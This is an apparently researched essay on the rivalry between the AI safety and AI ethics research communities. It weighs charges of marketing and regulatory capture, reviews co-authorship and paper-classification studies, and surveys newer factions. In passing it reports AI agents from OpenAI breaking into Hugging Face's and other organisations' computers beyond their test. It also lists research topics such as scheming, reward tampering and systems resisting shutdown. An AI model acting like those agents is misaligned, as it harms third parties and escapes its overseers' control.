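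Kasirzadeh's theory also has a moral difficulty that simulations won't resolve. If an unfair system matters because it weakens society, it matters less when society can bear it, and unjust societies can be very stable. The people whom the police wrongly arrest may be too few, or too powerless, for their treatment to endanger anyone else. AI ethics began with such cases. Kasirzadeh doesn't claim to cover every social risk, because she says that not all of them have existential implications. Her theory gives safety researchers a reason to study surveillance and misinformation, but many ethics researchers would say that a wrongful arrest is reason enough by itself.

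### If both sides agreed on the facts

The two communities would still disagree about some things even if they agreed on how likely each harm is, when it might happen, what would cause it and what each remedy would do.

One disagreement is over how to compare risks with the same expected number of deaths. Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes. The first removes a one-in-100,000 chance that AI will kill all eight billion people. The second fixes a medical system that will otherwise certainly kill 80,000 patients, most of them poor. Both prevent 80,000 expected deaths. A longtermist will choose the first, for the sake of future people. Someone who cares most about fairness may choose the second, because the same people keep being harmed by a technology that mostly benefits others. *The Economics of p(doom)* asks how much a planner would pay to eliminate the chance of catastrophe.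 The answer depends on whose losses the planner counts, and whether a loss counts for more when it falls on people who already have less.

They would also disagree about responsibility. Both sides could accept everything in the August reports and still argue over whether OpenAI should pay for damage that it didn't intend and only partly foresaw. Similarly, two people could agree exactly on how dangerous a new model is and still disagree about the burden of proof. One may want the company to show that the model is safe before training it, while the other wants critics to show that it's dangerous.

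They would also disagree about who may decide. If researchers solved alignment completely, a company could build a superintelligence that always did what its owner wanted. That would remove Yudkowsky's main fear but worsen Whittaker's, because the owner would have more power than any company has ever had. If voters instead controlled every AI laboratory, they might choose, after a long and fair debate, to accept a 1 per cent chance of extinction in return for cheap medicine and shorter working hours. The complaint about unelected technology leaders would then no longer apply, but Yudkowsky would be as alarmed as he was before the vote.

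## When did disagreement become a judgement of motives?

Torres and Gebru had questioned longtermists' motives before 2023, but the pause letter brought such charges into the general news. On 31 March, three days after the letter became public, Margaret Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that the letter set out priorities and a narrative that served the Future of Life Institute's supporters. She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The same day, Brian Merchant told readers in his Los Angeles Times column *Afraid of AI?* (2023) that the start-ups selling AI wanted them to be frightened of it.

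Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. The Musk Foundation is a major donor to the institute, but Tegmark said Elon Musk had no role in drafting the letter. Tegmark found it "hilarious" that people thought Musk was using the letter to slow down a competitor.

Mitchell's remark about privilege is a fair comment on how people notice danger. People whom facial recognition has never mistaken for a wanted criminal may well leave that off a list of AI's harms, which is a good reason to let more people contribute to the list. But we can't use her remark to judge whether the harms already listed are real, and extinction would kill poor people as well as rich people.

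Some people who wrote about extinction also addressed present harms. The letter also cited work by Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, who had argued that the AI already in use could affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She told Reuters that AI doesn't need to reach human-level intelligence to make those risks worse. She also thought it "pretty rich" of Musk to sign a letter about propaganda after reports that misinformation had risen on Twitter under his ownership. That criticism of Musk may be fair, but his signature doesn't weaken the letter's warning about propaganda, and she studies misinformation herself.

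Gebru repeated the charge of privilege in a November 2026 interview with Duran (2026), *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*. She said billionaires worry about AI because "they're so privileged they can't think of anything else in the world attacking them." That's plausible for some billionaires, but it doesn't explain why a graduate student on a modest stipend worries about the same thing.

### The charges against ethics researchers

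Safety people most often explain their disagreement with ethics researchers by saying that ethics researchers deny what AI can do, as Scott Aaronson suspected when he heard the phrase "stochastic parrot". Gebru told Duran that reporters ask how she knows that "magical machine gods don't exist", and that she tells them she isn't the person to ask. She means that whoever claims such a machine is possible should supply the evidence. That is a reasonable answer about hypothetical machines, but less so about abilities that AI systems have already shown, such as breaking into another company's computers.

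Many people who work on AI's present harms don't deny its future risks. Miranda Bogen runs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. In a September 2026 interview with Between The Lines, *AI Potential Danger Provokes Calls for Development Slow Down, Regulation*, she said that her organisation hadn't focused on AI that improves itself because it was thinking about the technology already in people's lives. She added that both worries arise because companies decide to go ahead very quickly and leave too little time to ask whether they should.

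Yudkowsky guessed that bias researchers broadened the word "safety" to kill efforts against extinction, which amounts to accusing them of fighting over territory. Alondra Nelson's account of the word is effectively a reply, because if safety work always had a broad scope, ethics researchers took nothing from anyone. Bender and Hanna invited a similar suspicion when they told readers to listen to scholars who practise peer review, since that would exclude much of the safety community. But someone who sincerely believes that peer review catches nonsense would give the same advice as someone protecting her job, so readers can't infer the motive from the advice.

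Conservatives, with their phrase "woke AI", have accused ethics researchers of political allegiance more than safety researchers have. But the friendly forum post that called Gebru's side natural allies referred to them in its title as "AI 4 Social Justice actors". Ethics researchers could reply that they have never hidden their political aims. Lazar and Nelson included social justice and democracy in their definition of safety. A political aim may explain why someone chose to audit facial analysis software, but anyone who doubts the error rates can repeat the test.

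Political labels are also a poor guide to either community. In *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, a hostile opinion piece in a conservative outlet, Wilcox (2026) calls effective altruism a "bizarre, left-wing ideology", while Gebru and Torres trace the same movement to eugenics.

### When a speaker's interests matter

A speaker's interests matter much less when listeners can check his reasons than when they have to take his word. OpenAI might like people to think its agents are formidable, but nobody has to rely on OpenAI alone for what the agents did to Hugging Face, because METR examined their behaviour and Hugging Face had announced the intrusion itself. By contrast, Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Listeners can examine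 his arguments, but they can't check the number.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some danger is real, and then an expert warns about it. If the expert would give this warning nine times out of ten when the danger is real and two times out of ten when it isn't, the listener should raise her estimate to one in three. But if the warning helps to sell the expert's product, he might give it nine times out of ten either way. In that case she learns nothing from it and should stay at 10 per cent. She shouldn't go down to zero, because a warning he would have given anyway isn't evidence that he is wrong.

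A speaker's interests can also matter when he offers evidence, because he may have chosen which evidence to show. A company that publishes ten reassuring test results may have run twenty tests. The remedy is to ask for the other results, which is one reason people on both sides want outsiders to have more access.

A warning is better evidence of sincerity when the speaker gives something up to make it. Geoffrey Hinton relied on this in 2023 when he responded to Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain. Ng had said that large technology companies were "lying" about some of AI's risks to bring in strict regulation and shut down competition, as VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* reports. Hinton called this a conspiracy theory. In a post that Business Insider quotes, he said that his leaving Google to speak freely about the threat was a "datapoint" against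 it.

Hinton later weakened his own reply to Ng. In Storyboard18's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks*, he calls the story of the honest scientist who had to leave Google to tell the truth "a myth". He left because he was 75 and could no longer program effectively, and leaving let him talk about the risks more freely. He gave up less for his opinions than his reply implied. But he no longer worked for a company that might gain from what he said, and he agrees with the critics that nobody can take a company's money without being influenced by it.

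The same standard applies to everyone else in the argument. The technology newsletter Big Technology observes that whistleblowers can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups. Critics of AI also have things to sell. Gebru had a book to discuss with Duran, and the notes for Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (2026), Bender and Hanna's podcast, direct listeners to their book and merchandise. Dismissing people's views for this reason would exclude almost everyone.

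### Testing the marketing charge

Merchant made a version of this charge against OpenAI. In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, he argued that frightening customers does no harm to a company that sells "the fearsome power that your service promises". Tech Policy Lab reports that Bender made a similar point to the BBC in May 2026, calling the companies' warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

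Gebru gave the fullest recent version of this criticism on 1 October 2026. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, she says that Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems".

Many people with no AI to sell warn about its dangers, and some people who sell it don't, which is not what we would expect if marketing explained the warnings. Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many rationalists read, makes this case in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Hinton and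 Yoshua Bengio now campaign about the danger without working for an AI company, while Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with them, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

Alexander concludes that experts outside the companies are "just as concerned" as those inside. The survey result he gives doesn't compare the two groups, so it supports only the weaker claim that a great many outsiders are worried. That is enough to refute the idea that the companies invented the fear to sell chatbots.

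The companies' leaders also held these beliefs before they had anything to sell. Alexander links to the record of a 2013 debate in which Amodei discussed the risk of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate on safety. This is good evidence that he believes what he says, but weaker evidence about why Anthropic's press office repeats it, because a sincere belief can also be good publicity.

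It is doubtful that talk of AI killing everyone is good publicity. Big Technology argues that such talk leads to hearings, pauses on data centres and slower growth, just when AI companies must grow quickly to justify their valuations. It writes that the warnings would be "a massive failure" as marketing.

The two companies' stock-market plans offer a rough test. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down, just as Anthropic seemed about to go public. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* suggested that Anthropic's bankers might have to lower the price or delay the sale. The same day Altman said OpenAI no longer planned to list that year, because it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public".

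Gebru told Duran that the companies had been "amping up this rhetoric" with share sales and defence contracts in view, and that "now they're using it as an excuse not to IPO." If the same motive explains both selling shares and not selling them, no decision about selling shares could be evidence against it. She may still be right about OpenAI, because Altman gave up very little by announcing a delay. The company had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready to list until the following year.

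Anthropic's share sale went ahead in the autumn, and Wilcox puts the resulting valuation at roughly $1.5 trillion. So the warnings didn't ruin the company, but nobody can say what its valuation would have been without them. In September, one of its large investors had predicted no trouble, since the market "knows how to price risk."

Stopping work is harder to explain as advertising than speeches are, because a company that only wanted to look powerful could describe a frightening model and then sell it. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models, and the Wall Street Journal reported a day later that the company was shelving a model planned for release in October.

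However, the pause came after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and a company might stop for fear of lawsuits without considering extinction. Gebru had asked for a discussion of "faulty, unreliable systems", and a system that its makers can't contain within a test is faulty. She could have counted the pause as support for her claims about the products, though not for her claims about marketing.

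### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it was supposed to control. Gebru told Democracy Now! that this was "what is actually happening". *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) opens the discussion with a set of voluntary safety standards that Trump and a group of technology executives had announced two days before the interview. In her view, the companies were lobbying to police themselves so that nobody would use the laws already in force against them.

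Gebru thinks that large companies want to supervise themselves, which is almost the opposite of what Ng had accused them of. He thought they wanted strict laws that they could afford to obey and small rivals couldn't. A company might want strict rules for its rivals and loose ones for itself, but critics need to specify which law or agreement they mean before anyone can tell whether a company is getting what it wants.

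The evidence from September 2026 mostly favours Gebru on the companies' self-supervision. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the American government's centre for testing AI models, told the Associated Press that the companies were promising to set their own terms for audits and choose the auditors, rather than asking for more oversight from that centre. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, expected the largest companies to build a wall around their industry and use "the safety as the reason."

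In the companies' defence, Amodei had also proposed regulating the most advanced models in America, and Anthropic says it has called for regulation for years. Trump had shown little interest in passing any. Voluntary audits may have been all the companies could offer that autumn, though such audits were also very convenient for them.

LeCun's version of the charge didn't depend on anyone lying. He told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research and open-source code. Alexander's evidence of sincerity doesn't answer this charge, because sincere people can still be very useful to someone insincere. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked on AI safety, wrote in a comment on the LessWrong post *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that he didn't think supporters of regulation had thought very much about how regulatory capture might make extinction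 more likely. Others with experience of AI policy say that nearly everyone serious has thought about it. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, a 2025 paper in *AI & Society* argues that AI safety rules are particularly easy for powerful companies to capture.

### Companies and independent researchers

In October Gebru named three company heads. In November she described the pause letter, and a similar letter from 2015, as something "these men" write every few years. The charge of marketing makes much less sense for the letters, because the pause letter asked companies to stop training their best models, and most of its signers had no such model to sell.

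Daniel Kokotajlo's case shows that it is misleading to treat the companies and the people who fear extinction as one group. He left OpenAI in 2024 and, according to Alexander, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. He now leads an organisation that warns about AI, and he advised Jacob Coxon before Coxon resigned from Anthropic. When the companies' chief executives started to sound like him in September 2026, he told the Associated Press, as Gebru might have, that their talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect this political will".

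Researchers aren't always fully independent of the companies. Amuse on X points out that a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, recommended more than $2 million in 2025 for Kokotajlo's organisation, though the newsletter acknowledges that no document shows Tallinn telling anyone what to post. Kokotajlo has attacked the companies, which suggests that the money hasn't bought his loyalty to Anthropic. But it may have helped him to be heard, and researchers who share a funder and read the same work can repeat each other's mistakes in good faith.

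That complicates some sensible advice that Qureshi reports from a journalist who covers AI. The journalist's editors almost always ask whether a claim about AI's abilities is "just marketing", a habit they picked up during the cryptocurrency boom. She thinks this habit has become its own bias. She recommends asking people in companies, universities, both political parties and independent groups about the claim. If many of them agree, as they do about AI's use in cyberattacks, the claim probably isn't hype. This method works best when the people she asks formed their opinions separately.

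### How much hostility was there?

Nobody seems to have published a survey of how the two communities feel about each other. There are only impressions, mostly from people who had already taken a side.

After the extinction-risk statement of May 2023, one participant on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that hostility on Twitter had increased and seemed to come mainly from the ethics side. Olle Häggström, also from the safety side, had the same impression. The forum writer conceded that he might have just been looking out for it more. He also accused Torres of consistently acting in bad faith and wondered whether it was time to "start defecting back", perhaps even by suing for defamation in the worst cases. He hoped someone would talk him out of his pessimism, and one person replied that it was better to keep doing kind and careful work and ignore the people who sneer.

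Open mockery is easier to find on the ethics side. Bender and Hanna introduce their podcast as a search for "catharsis" in which they take the worst AI hype and "pop it with the sharpest needles we can find". Their target is a whole industry, not only people who fear extinction, and listeners expect jokes. Contempt on the safety side was quieter, such as the view that fairness research is close to useless. Counting insults on Twitter would make the hostility look more one-sided than it was, because the count would miss this quieter contempt.

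Researchers could start with the feeling thermometer that political scientists use on voters. They could ask people at FAccT, AIES and several safety workshops which community they belong to, if either, and then ask them to rate both from 0 to 100. They should also ask for ratings of AI companies, because an ethics researcher who gives safety researchers 30 and OpenAI 5 distinguishes between them, unlike one who gives both 5. They could replace the question about a child's marriage with one about whether respondents would write a paper with someone from the other community or hire one of its students.

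The survey should then ask what each side believes the other thinks. Safety researchers could estimate what share of ethics researchers believe that language models can carry out a cyberattack, and ethics researchers could estimate what share of safety researchers consider biased hiring software a serious problem. Comparing these guesses with the real answers would show how much each side misjudges the other's views. If the people whose guesses are least accurate also dislike the other side most, telling them the real answers might reduce that dislike.

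Even that wouldn't show whether people judge an argument by who makes it. To test this, researchers could give everyone the same paragraph about a flaw in an AI system, tell half of them that an alignment researcher wrote it and the other half that a fairness researcher did, and ask how convincing they found it.

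## Does the research literature show conflict, or mostly silence?

Thousands of people in the two communities write research papers, but only a few are known for arguing in public, so the papers are a better guide than Twitter to how ordinary members treat each other. Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers with whom, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what researchers write in papers about the other field. Both found a divide between the communities but very little conflict.

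### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. They built a network from the remaining 6,442 papers, linking any two authors who had written a paper together. They left out authors with only one paper because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse.

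Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join two people of the same kind. Here, a link means that two people have written a paper together. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara work on safety, while Dev, Ella and Finn work on ethics. The three safety researchers have all written with each other, which makes three links. Dev has written with Ella, and Ella with Finn, which makes two more. The sixth link is between Cara and Dev. Five of the six links are within a group, so homophily is 83 per cent. The figure for each group is lower, because the link between Cara and Dev is included in both groups' totals. Safety researchers have three of their four links with each other (75 per cent), and ethics researchers have two of their three (67 per cent).

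The real network looks much the same. Homophily is 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. To test whether this could be chance, Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors a thousand times. With random labels, about half the links would join people with the same label. They also rewired the links at random while keeping each author's number of links the same. Both methods produced homophily this high very rarely, if at all.

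Roytburg and Miller show that people who have used only one side's keywords seldom write with people who have used only the other's. Their conclusion that more than four in five collaborations stay within one field is too strong, because the percentages almost certainly leave out links to "mixed" authors, the 51 per cent who had used both kinds of keyword. The three homophily figures fit together exactly if those links don't count, and so do the study's others. Suppose a seventh researcher, Gita, is mixed and has written with all six of the others. The network now has twelve links, only five of which join two people on the same side, and everyone in safety is at most two steps from everyone in ethics. Homophily is still 83 per cent, because none of Gita's links count.

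It is hard to know how many of the mixed authors really work on both subjects, because some keywords also match unrelated papers. The safety list includes "explainability", "testing" and "validation", and the ethics list includes "transparency" and "copyright". In a trial on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the keywords found 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but they also wrongly matched 41 per cent of the other papers for safety and 56 per cent for ethics. The language model later removed many irrelevant papers and assigned a field to each paper it kept, but Roytburg and Miller still used keyword counts to classify authors as safety, ethics or mixed.

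They also built a network that links papers sharing an author. In it, homophily is 71.2 per cent overall but only 46.5 per cent for safety papers. When a safety paper shares an author with a paper that is purely safety or purely ethics, the second paper is slightly more likely to be about ethics. Stray keywords must explain some of that, but the result would be strange if the two communities refused to have anything to do with each other.

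### Do a few people hold the two fields together?

In the abstract of the version published in July 2026, Roytburg and Miller say that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields, but their results are about authors. For each pair of one safety author and one ethics author, they traced the shortest chain of co-authors linking them. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors appeared on 88.1 per cent of these chains, and the best-connected 1 per cent appeared on 58 per cent.

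In the shuffled networks, the same 5 per cent of authors appeared on 86.4 per cent of the chains, so nearly all of this concentration has nothing to do with safety and ethics. A few professors with large research groups co-write papers with many people, and chains between almost any two sets of authors will run through them.

Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the fields extremely fragile. After they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the top 1 per cent no longer appeared on any chain. But 1 per cent of the network's 4,564 authors is about 46 people, so removing 100 would take out most or all of them. The top 1 per cent also disappeared from the chains in the shuffled networks.

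A better measure of separation is the share of author pairs connected by a short chain. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are random, which is a real but modest gap. The figure for pairs of ethics researchers is only 15 per cent, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. By seven steps, the difference between within-field and cross-field pairs is no longer statistically significant.

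Co-authorship also can't show whether people dislike each other, because researchers mostly write with their students and colleagues, who tend to work on similar problems. Roytburg and Miller don't compare safety and ethics with another pair of neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and computational linguistics, so we can't tell whether this gap is unusually wide.

### Four ways to treat the other field

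Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at whether papers discuss the other field at all. In the latest revision of their study, a language model scored 3,555 papers from 1 to 4 on two scales. The first, engagement, is how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions or with the tensions between the two. The second, integration, is how far it brings the two fields' concerns into one account. High and low scores on the two scales give four modes:

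| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What such a paper does | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Stays within its own field | 3,392 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | Includes both fields' concerns but not their disagreements | 72 (24 ethics, 48 safety) |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Sets out the disagreements and looks for common ground | 59 (21 ethics, 38 safety) |
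| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Tries to discredit the other field | 32 (26 ethics, 6 safety) |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4 per cent of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this mode as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between the fields, but the language model measured only silence, because its instructions were to give the lowest engagement score to any paper that never addresses the other field. A paper on measuring fairness in credit scores would be "disengaged" even if its author had never heard of AI safety.

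Confrontation is rare, and usually a side issue in the papers where it occurs. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote one ethics paper that calls worries about loss of control "an extremely premature set of concerns" and another that warns policymakers against "speculative fiction masquerading as expertise". Their examples from safety papers are much milder. One argues that machines should be stable and safe rather than full ethical agents, a disagreement with people who want to build moral reasoning into machines. Another says that arguments against language models having beliefs "rest on a mistake", and neither paper opposes research on discrimination.

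Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48 per cent against 0.34 per cent), and safety papers were more likely to be bridging. This agrees with Olle Häggström's impression that the hostility comes mostly from ethicists. However, the two samples aren't equivalent. The ethics papers are the proceedings of FAccT and AIES, which routinely publish critical essays. The safety community had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used papers from an earlier review and from the websites of 35 organisations and some individual researchers, leaving out blog posts. The "Stochastic Parrots" paper appeared at FAccT, but the reply to Kelsey Piper that treated bias as a bounded problem was a forum post, so this method would miss it.

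The scoring also has errors. A human checked the language model's scores on 272 papers, and the two agreed only moderately at first. After a review of the disagreements, agreement was 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Errors of this size matter much more for the rare modes than for the common one. If one in a hundred of the "disengaged" papers was really confrontational, the number of confrontational papers would double. But even if the model had missed two-thirds of the papers in the three rare modes, about 86 per cent of all papers would still be disengaged.

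### What the papers are about

The two fields can work on the same problems without mentioning each other. To find out how often they do, one of the two researchers read the titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three categories of risk and of remedy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used the results, together with a comparison of the words each field uses, to map what the fields share:

| | Mainly AI ethics | Both fields | Mainly AI safety |
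|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Software that manages workers; no way to challenge a decision; data taken without consent; unequal effects of climate damage | Systems nobody can explain; unreliable benchmarks; undocumented data; weak governance; malicious use; conditions that differ from training | Tampering with rewards; unsafe exploration; systems that improve themselves; collusion between agents; misleading written reasoning |
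| Remedies | Participation by affected people; fairness across overlapping groups; openness from institutions | Audits; explaining models; testing resistance to attack | Tracing a model's internal circuits; monitoring its written reasoning; removing dangerous knowledge |

Ethics and safety researchers sometimes study different questions under the same heading, such as "explanation". Ethics researchers often ask what to tell someone who was denied a loan so that she can challenge the decision or change what led to it. Safety researchers are more likely to ask which parts of a network produced the answer, so that engineers can monitor or alter them. The two kinds of explanation may have little in common, because a map of a model's circuits wouldn't help the loan applicant.

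The counts behind this map would also surprise readers who know the two communities mainly from their public arguments. Among the risks in the ethics taxonomy, bias in automated decisions came up 843 times. Abuse of the workers who label data came up 16 times and AI's energy use 14 times, although both are prominent in Gebru's and Bender's public criticism. Among the safety risks, the most common was "suboptimal modeling choices", which came up 282 times. Systems that improve themselves came up 37 times, and systems that resist being switched off 34 times. A broader category about instrumental goals, such as gathering resources, came up 120 times.

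*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro of Data & Society, found something similar using a different method and more papers. It used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. Its definition of safety was narrower than Roytburg and Miller's, covering highly capable systems but not ordinary reliability. The number of safety papers still grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time. But of 2,182 safety papers, only 28 were mainly about controlling untrusted systems, scheming and deception, testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk, while 761 were mainly about interpretability, the study of how models work inside.

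Safety researchers may still care about catastrophe without mentioning it in their abstracts. Some study interpretability, for example, because they hope it will reveal deceptive systems. Companies and independent groups also publish much of their work on dangerous capabilities outside these conferences. Still, someone who read only the conference papers would see little of what the public argument was about.

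Silva's paper is itself a criticism of AI safety, and one of its figures could mislead. Silva reports that 11 per cent of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. But catastrophic risk on its own didn't count as such harm, so a paper about preventing human extinction could be recorded as not mentioning harm to people. The figures on race are harder to attribute to Silva's method. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva's definition put most work on social bias under ethics, which partly explains these low numbers, but safety researchers could still have said whom an unsafe system harms.

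### Did the two fields sharpen each other's ideas?

Only 91 of the 3,555 AI safety and AI ethics papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined, about 2.6 per cent, engage closely with the other field, whether in a friendly or a hostile way. Most authors on both sides worked without any visible pressure from the other. If the two communities had often improved each other's ideas, we would expect more of their papers to answer the other side's objections.

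In some cases the fields separately reached the same conclusion, as when both came to distrust tests that appear to measure something important. Ethics researchers complained that many benchmarks don't define what they are supposed to measure. Safety researchers found that a tool for detecting whether a model represents a sentence as true might instead be detecting whether the sentence contains a "not". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found this theme most often in papers that don't discuss the other field's position.

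Their comparison of abstracts also shows the two fields becoming more similar over time, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. That could reflect influence or, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out, authors using the same chatbots to polish their prose. A simpler possibility is that both fields began studying chatbots. Any of these could have happened without either field winning an argument with the other.

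Counting papers can understate influence, though, because it gives every paper the same weight. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is one of more than 1,700 papers in the ethics sample, but it changed how thousands of people talk about language models. An engineer may also start testing for bias because of critics she never cites.

The few papers that engage with the other field are more constructive than the public argument suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model record the position that each of the 163 papers in the three rarer modes took on every risk or remedy it discussed. Of the 1,254 positions, 70.9 per cent endorsed the risk or remedy, 26.3 per cent accepted it with conditions, and only 17, or 1.36 per cent, contested it. These figures probably understate the disagreement, because the list of risks included "misleading claims about AI capabilities and safety", and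 an author who dismissed talk of superintelligence as hype could count as endorsing that risk. The human check didn't cover this part of the study either.

Researchers in the two fields can often learn the most from each other about the conditions. One paper in the sample notes that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups. Silva lists several studies with similar findings about toxicity filters and alignment training that harm users from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. Their authors framed all of these studies as ethics research. A safety engineer who builds such a filter needs to know this but is unlikely to find it if she reads only safety papers.

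### Why was the argument so loud elsewhere?

The conferences had room for both sides. Silva counted 6,946 accepted papers at the ten conferences in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025. Two-thirds of the ethics papers appeared at the same general conferences as nearly all the safety papers, and a paper on deceptive models didn't keep out one on biased hiring. The Bletchley summit had four roundtables on risks, so including one subject could mean excluding another. Collins and Gieryn would both expect a fight over attention or authority to be worst where these are scarce, which was in newspapers and at government meetings.

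People who argue in public also choose more divisive subjects than the average researcher does. *Why They Disagree* (2025) classifies speakers' conclusions about AI as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. On extinction, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and only 16 neutral, while on AI's effects on human relationships, a third were neutral. The split between optimists and pessimists doesn't match the one between safety and ethics, because many ethics researchers are pessimistic about AI without fearing extinction. But the figures suggest that it is harder to join a debate about extinction without a strong view, whereas someone writing about better ways to measure fairness can avoid the subject altogether.

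The public argument may also have made the communities seem more uniform than they were. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes how exchanges like the one over the pause letter created the appearance of two opposed camps, and argues that this perceived conflict affects trust and collaboration. If so, public hostility could reduce joint research even if none of it appeared in journals. Roytburg and Miller's network can't test this, because it combines papers from before and after the letter. Comparing new collaborations in each year would be more informative, if the keywords could reliably tell the two sides apart.

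Researchers found little conflict partly because of where they looked. Much of the safety community argues on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and both communities argue on social media, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded all of these. Reviewers may also remove insults before a paper appears. But contempt can still get through review, because a researcher who thinks the other field is worthless can leave it out of her paper, and readers can't tell whether she dismissed it or had never heard of it.

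## Have new rivals and joint projects changed how the two define themselves?

In 2023 an AI ethics researcher could explain her work to a journalist by contrasting it with fears of extinction, and a safety researcher could contrast hers with AI ethics. By autumn 2026 the contrast was less useful, because both communities faced opponents who wanted almost no restrictions on AI, and some politicians were making both communities' arguments in the same speech.

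### The new rivals

The most powerful of these opponents are the accelerationists. Katie McQue's September 2026 guide for NPR, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes "effective accelerationists" as people who want to speed up AI because they expect it to bring medical advances and higher living standards. Their allies on the "tech right" add that regulation could let China overtake the United States.

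Accelerationists tend to treat the two communities as one. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, Marc Andreessen listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the names for what he saw as one long campaign against technology. In September 2026, President Trump also made no distinction between them when he dismissed calls for AI guardrails as part of a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", according to The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026).

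Opponents of regulation also use an accusation that ethics researchers had made against the safety side. Neil Chilson, a technology official in Trump's first administration, posted that AT&T sought regulation in 1913 and got a monopoly for 70 years, implying that AI companies ask for guardrails for the same reason. Gebru makes a similar charge, but she wants the companies held liable, while Chilson was casting doubt on new rules. An ethics researcher who says that talk of extinction serves the companies now has to explain how she differs from people who want the companies left alone.

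Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered another alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades because organisations adapt slowly. They expect people to stay in control of AI. This separates them from safety researchers who expect a sudden superintelligence, and from Bender and Hanna, who call AI a con. In 2023 Narayanan, Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard had criticised the extinction-risk statement, and most readers would have counted Narayanan on the ethics side. NPR gives the "normal technology" view its own heading.

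Populist politicians took up the subject too. Semafor's *MAGA commentator Steve Bannon predicts Republicans will hold the US House* reports that Bannon, Trump's former strategist, said AI was "right next to immigration, our top issue" for populist conservatives. He worried about children and jobs. In one speech, Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, complained, as Whittaker might have, that a handful of the world's richest people were making nearly all the decisions about AI, and warned, as Yudkowsky might have, that a machine more intelligent than people would escape human control.

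### Three guides to the factions

Journalists and commentators have tried to sort these people into camps, and their guides show how outsiders saw the two communities. The earliest of the three guides compared here is *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. They call the safety community "doomsayers" and the ethics community "reformers". The third faction, the "warriors", talks about national security and competition with China, some out of real concern and some for money.

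Schneier and Sanders say they agree with the reformers, and their names for the factions suggest it too. They also advise readers to infer a speaker's motives from his vocabulary, since one faction says "safety", another "ethics" and another "security". That was reasonable advice in 2023, but it would not work for Bernie Sanders, who uses all three factions' words.
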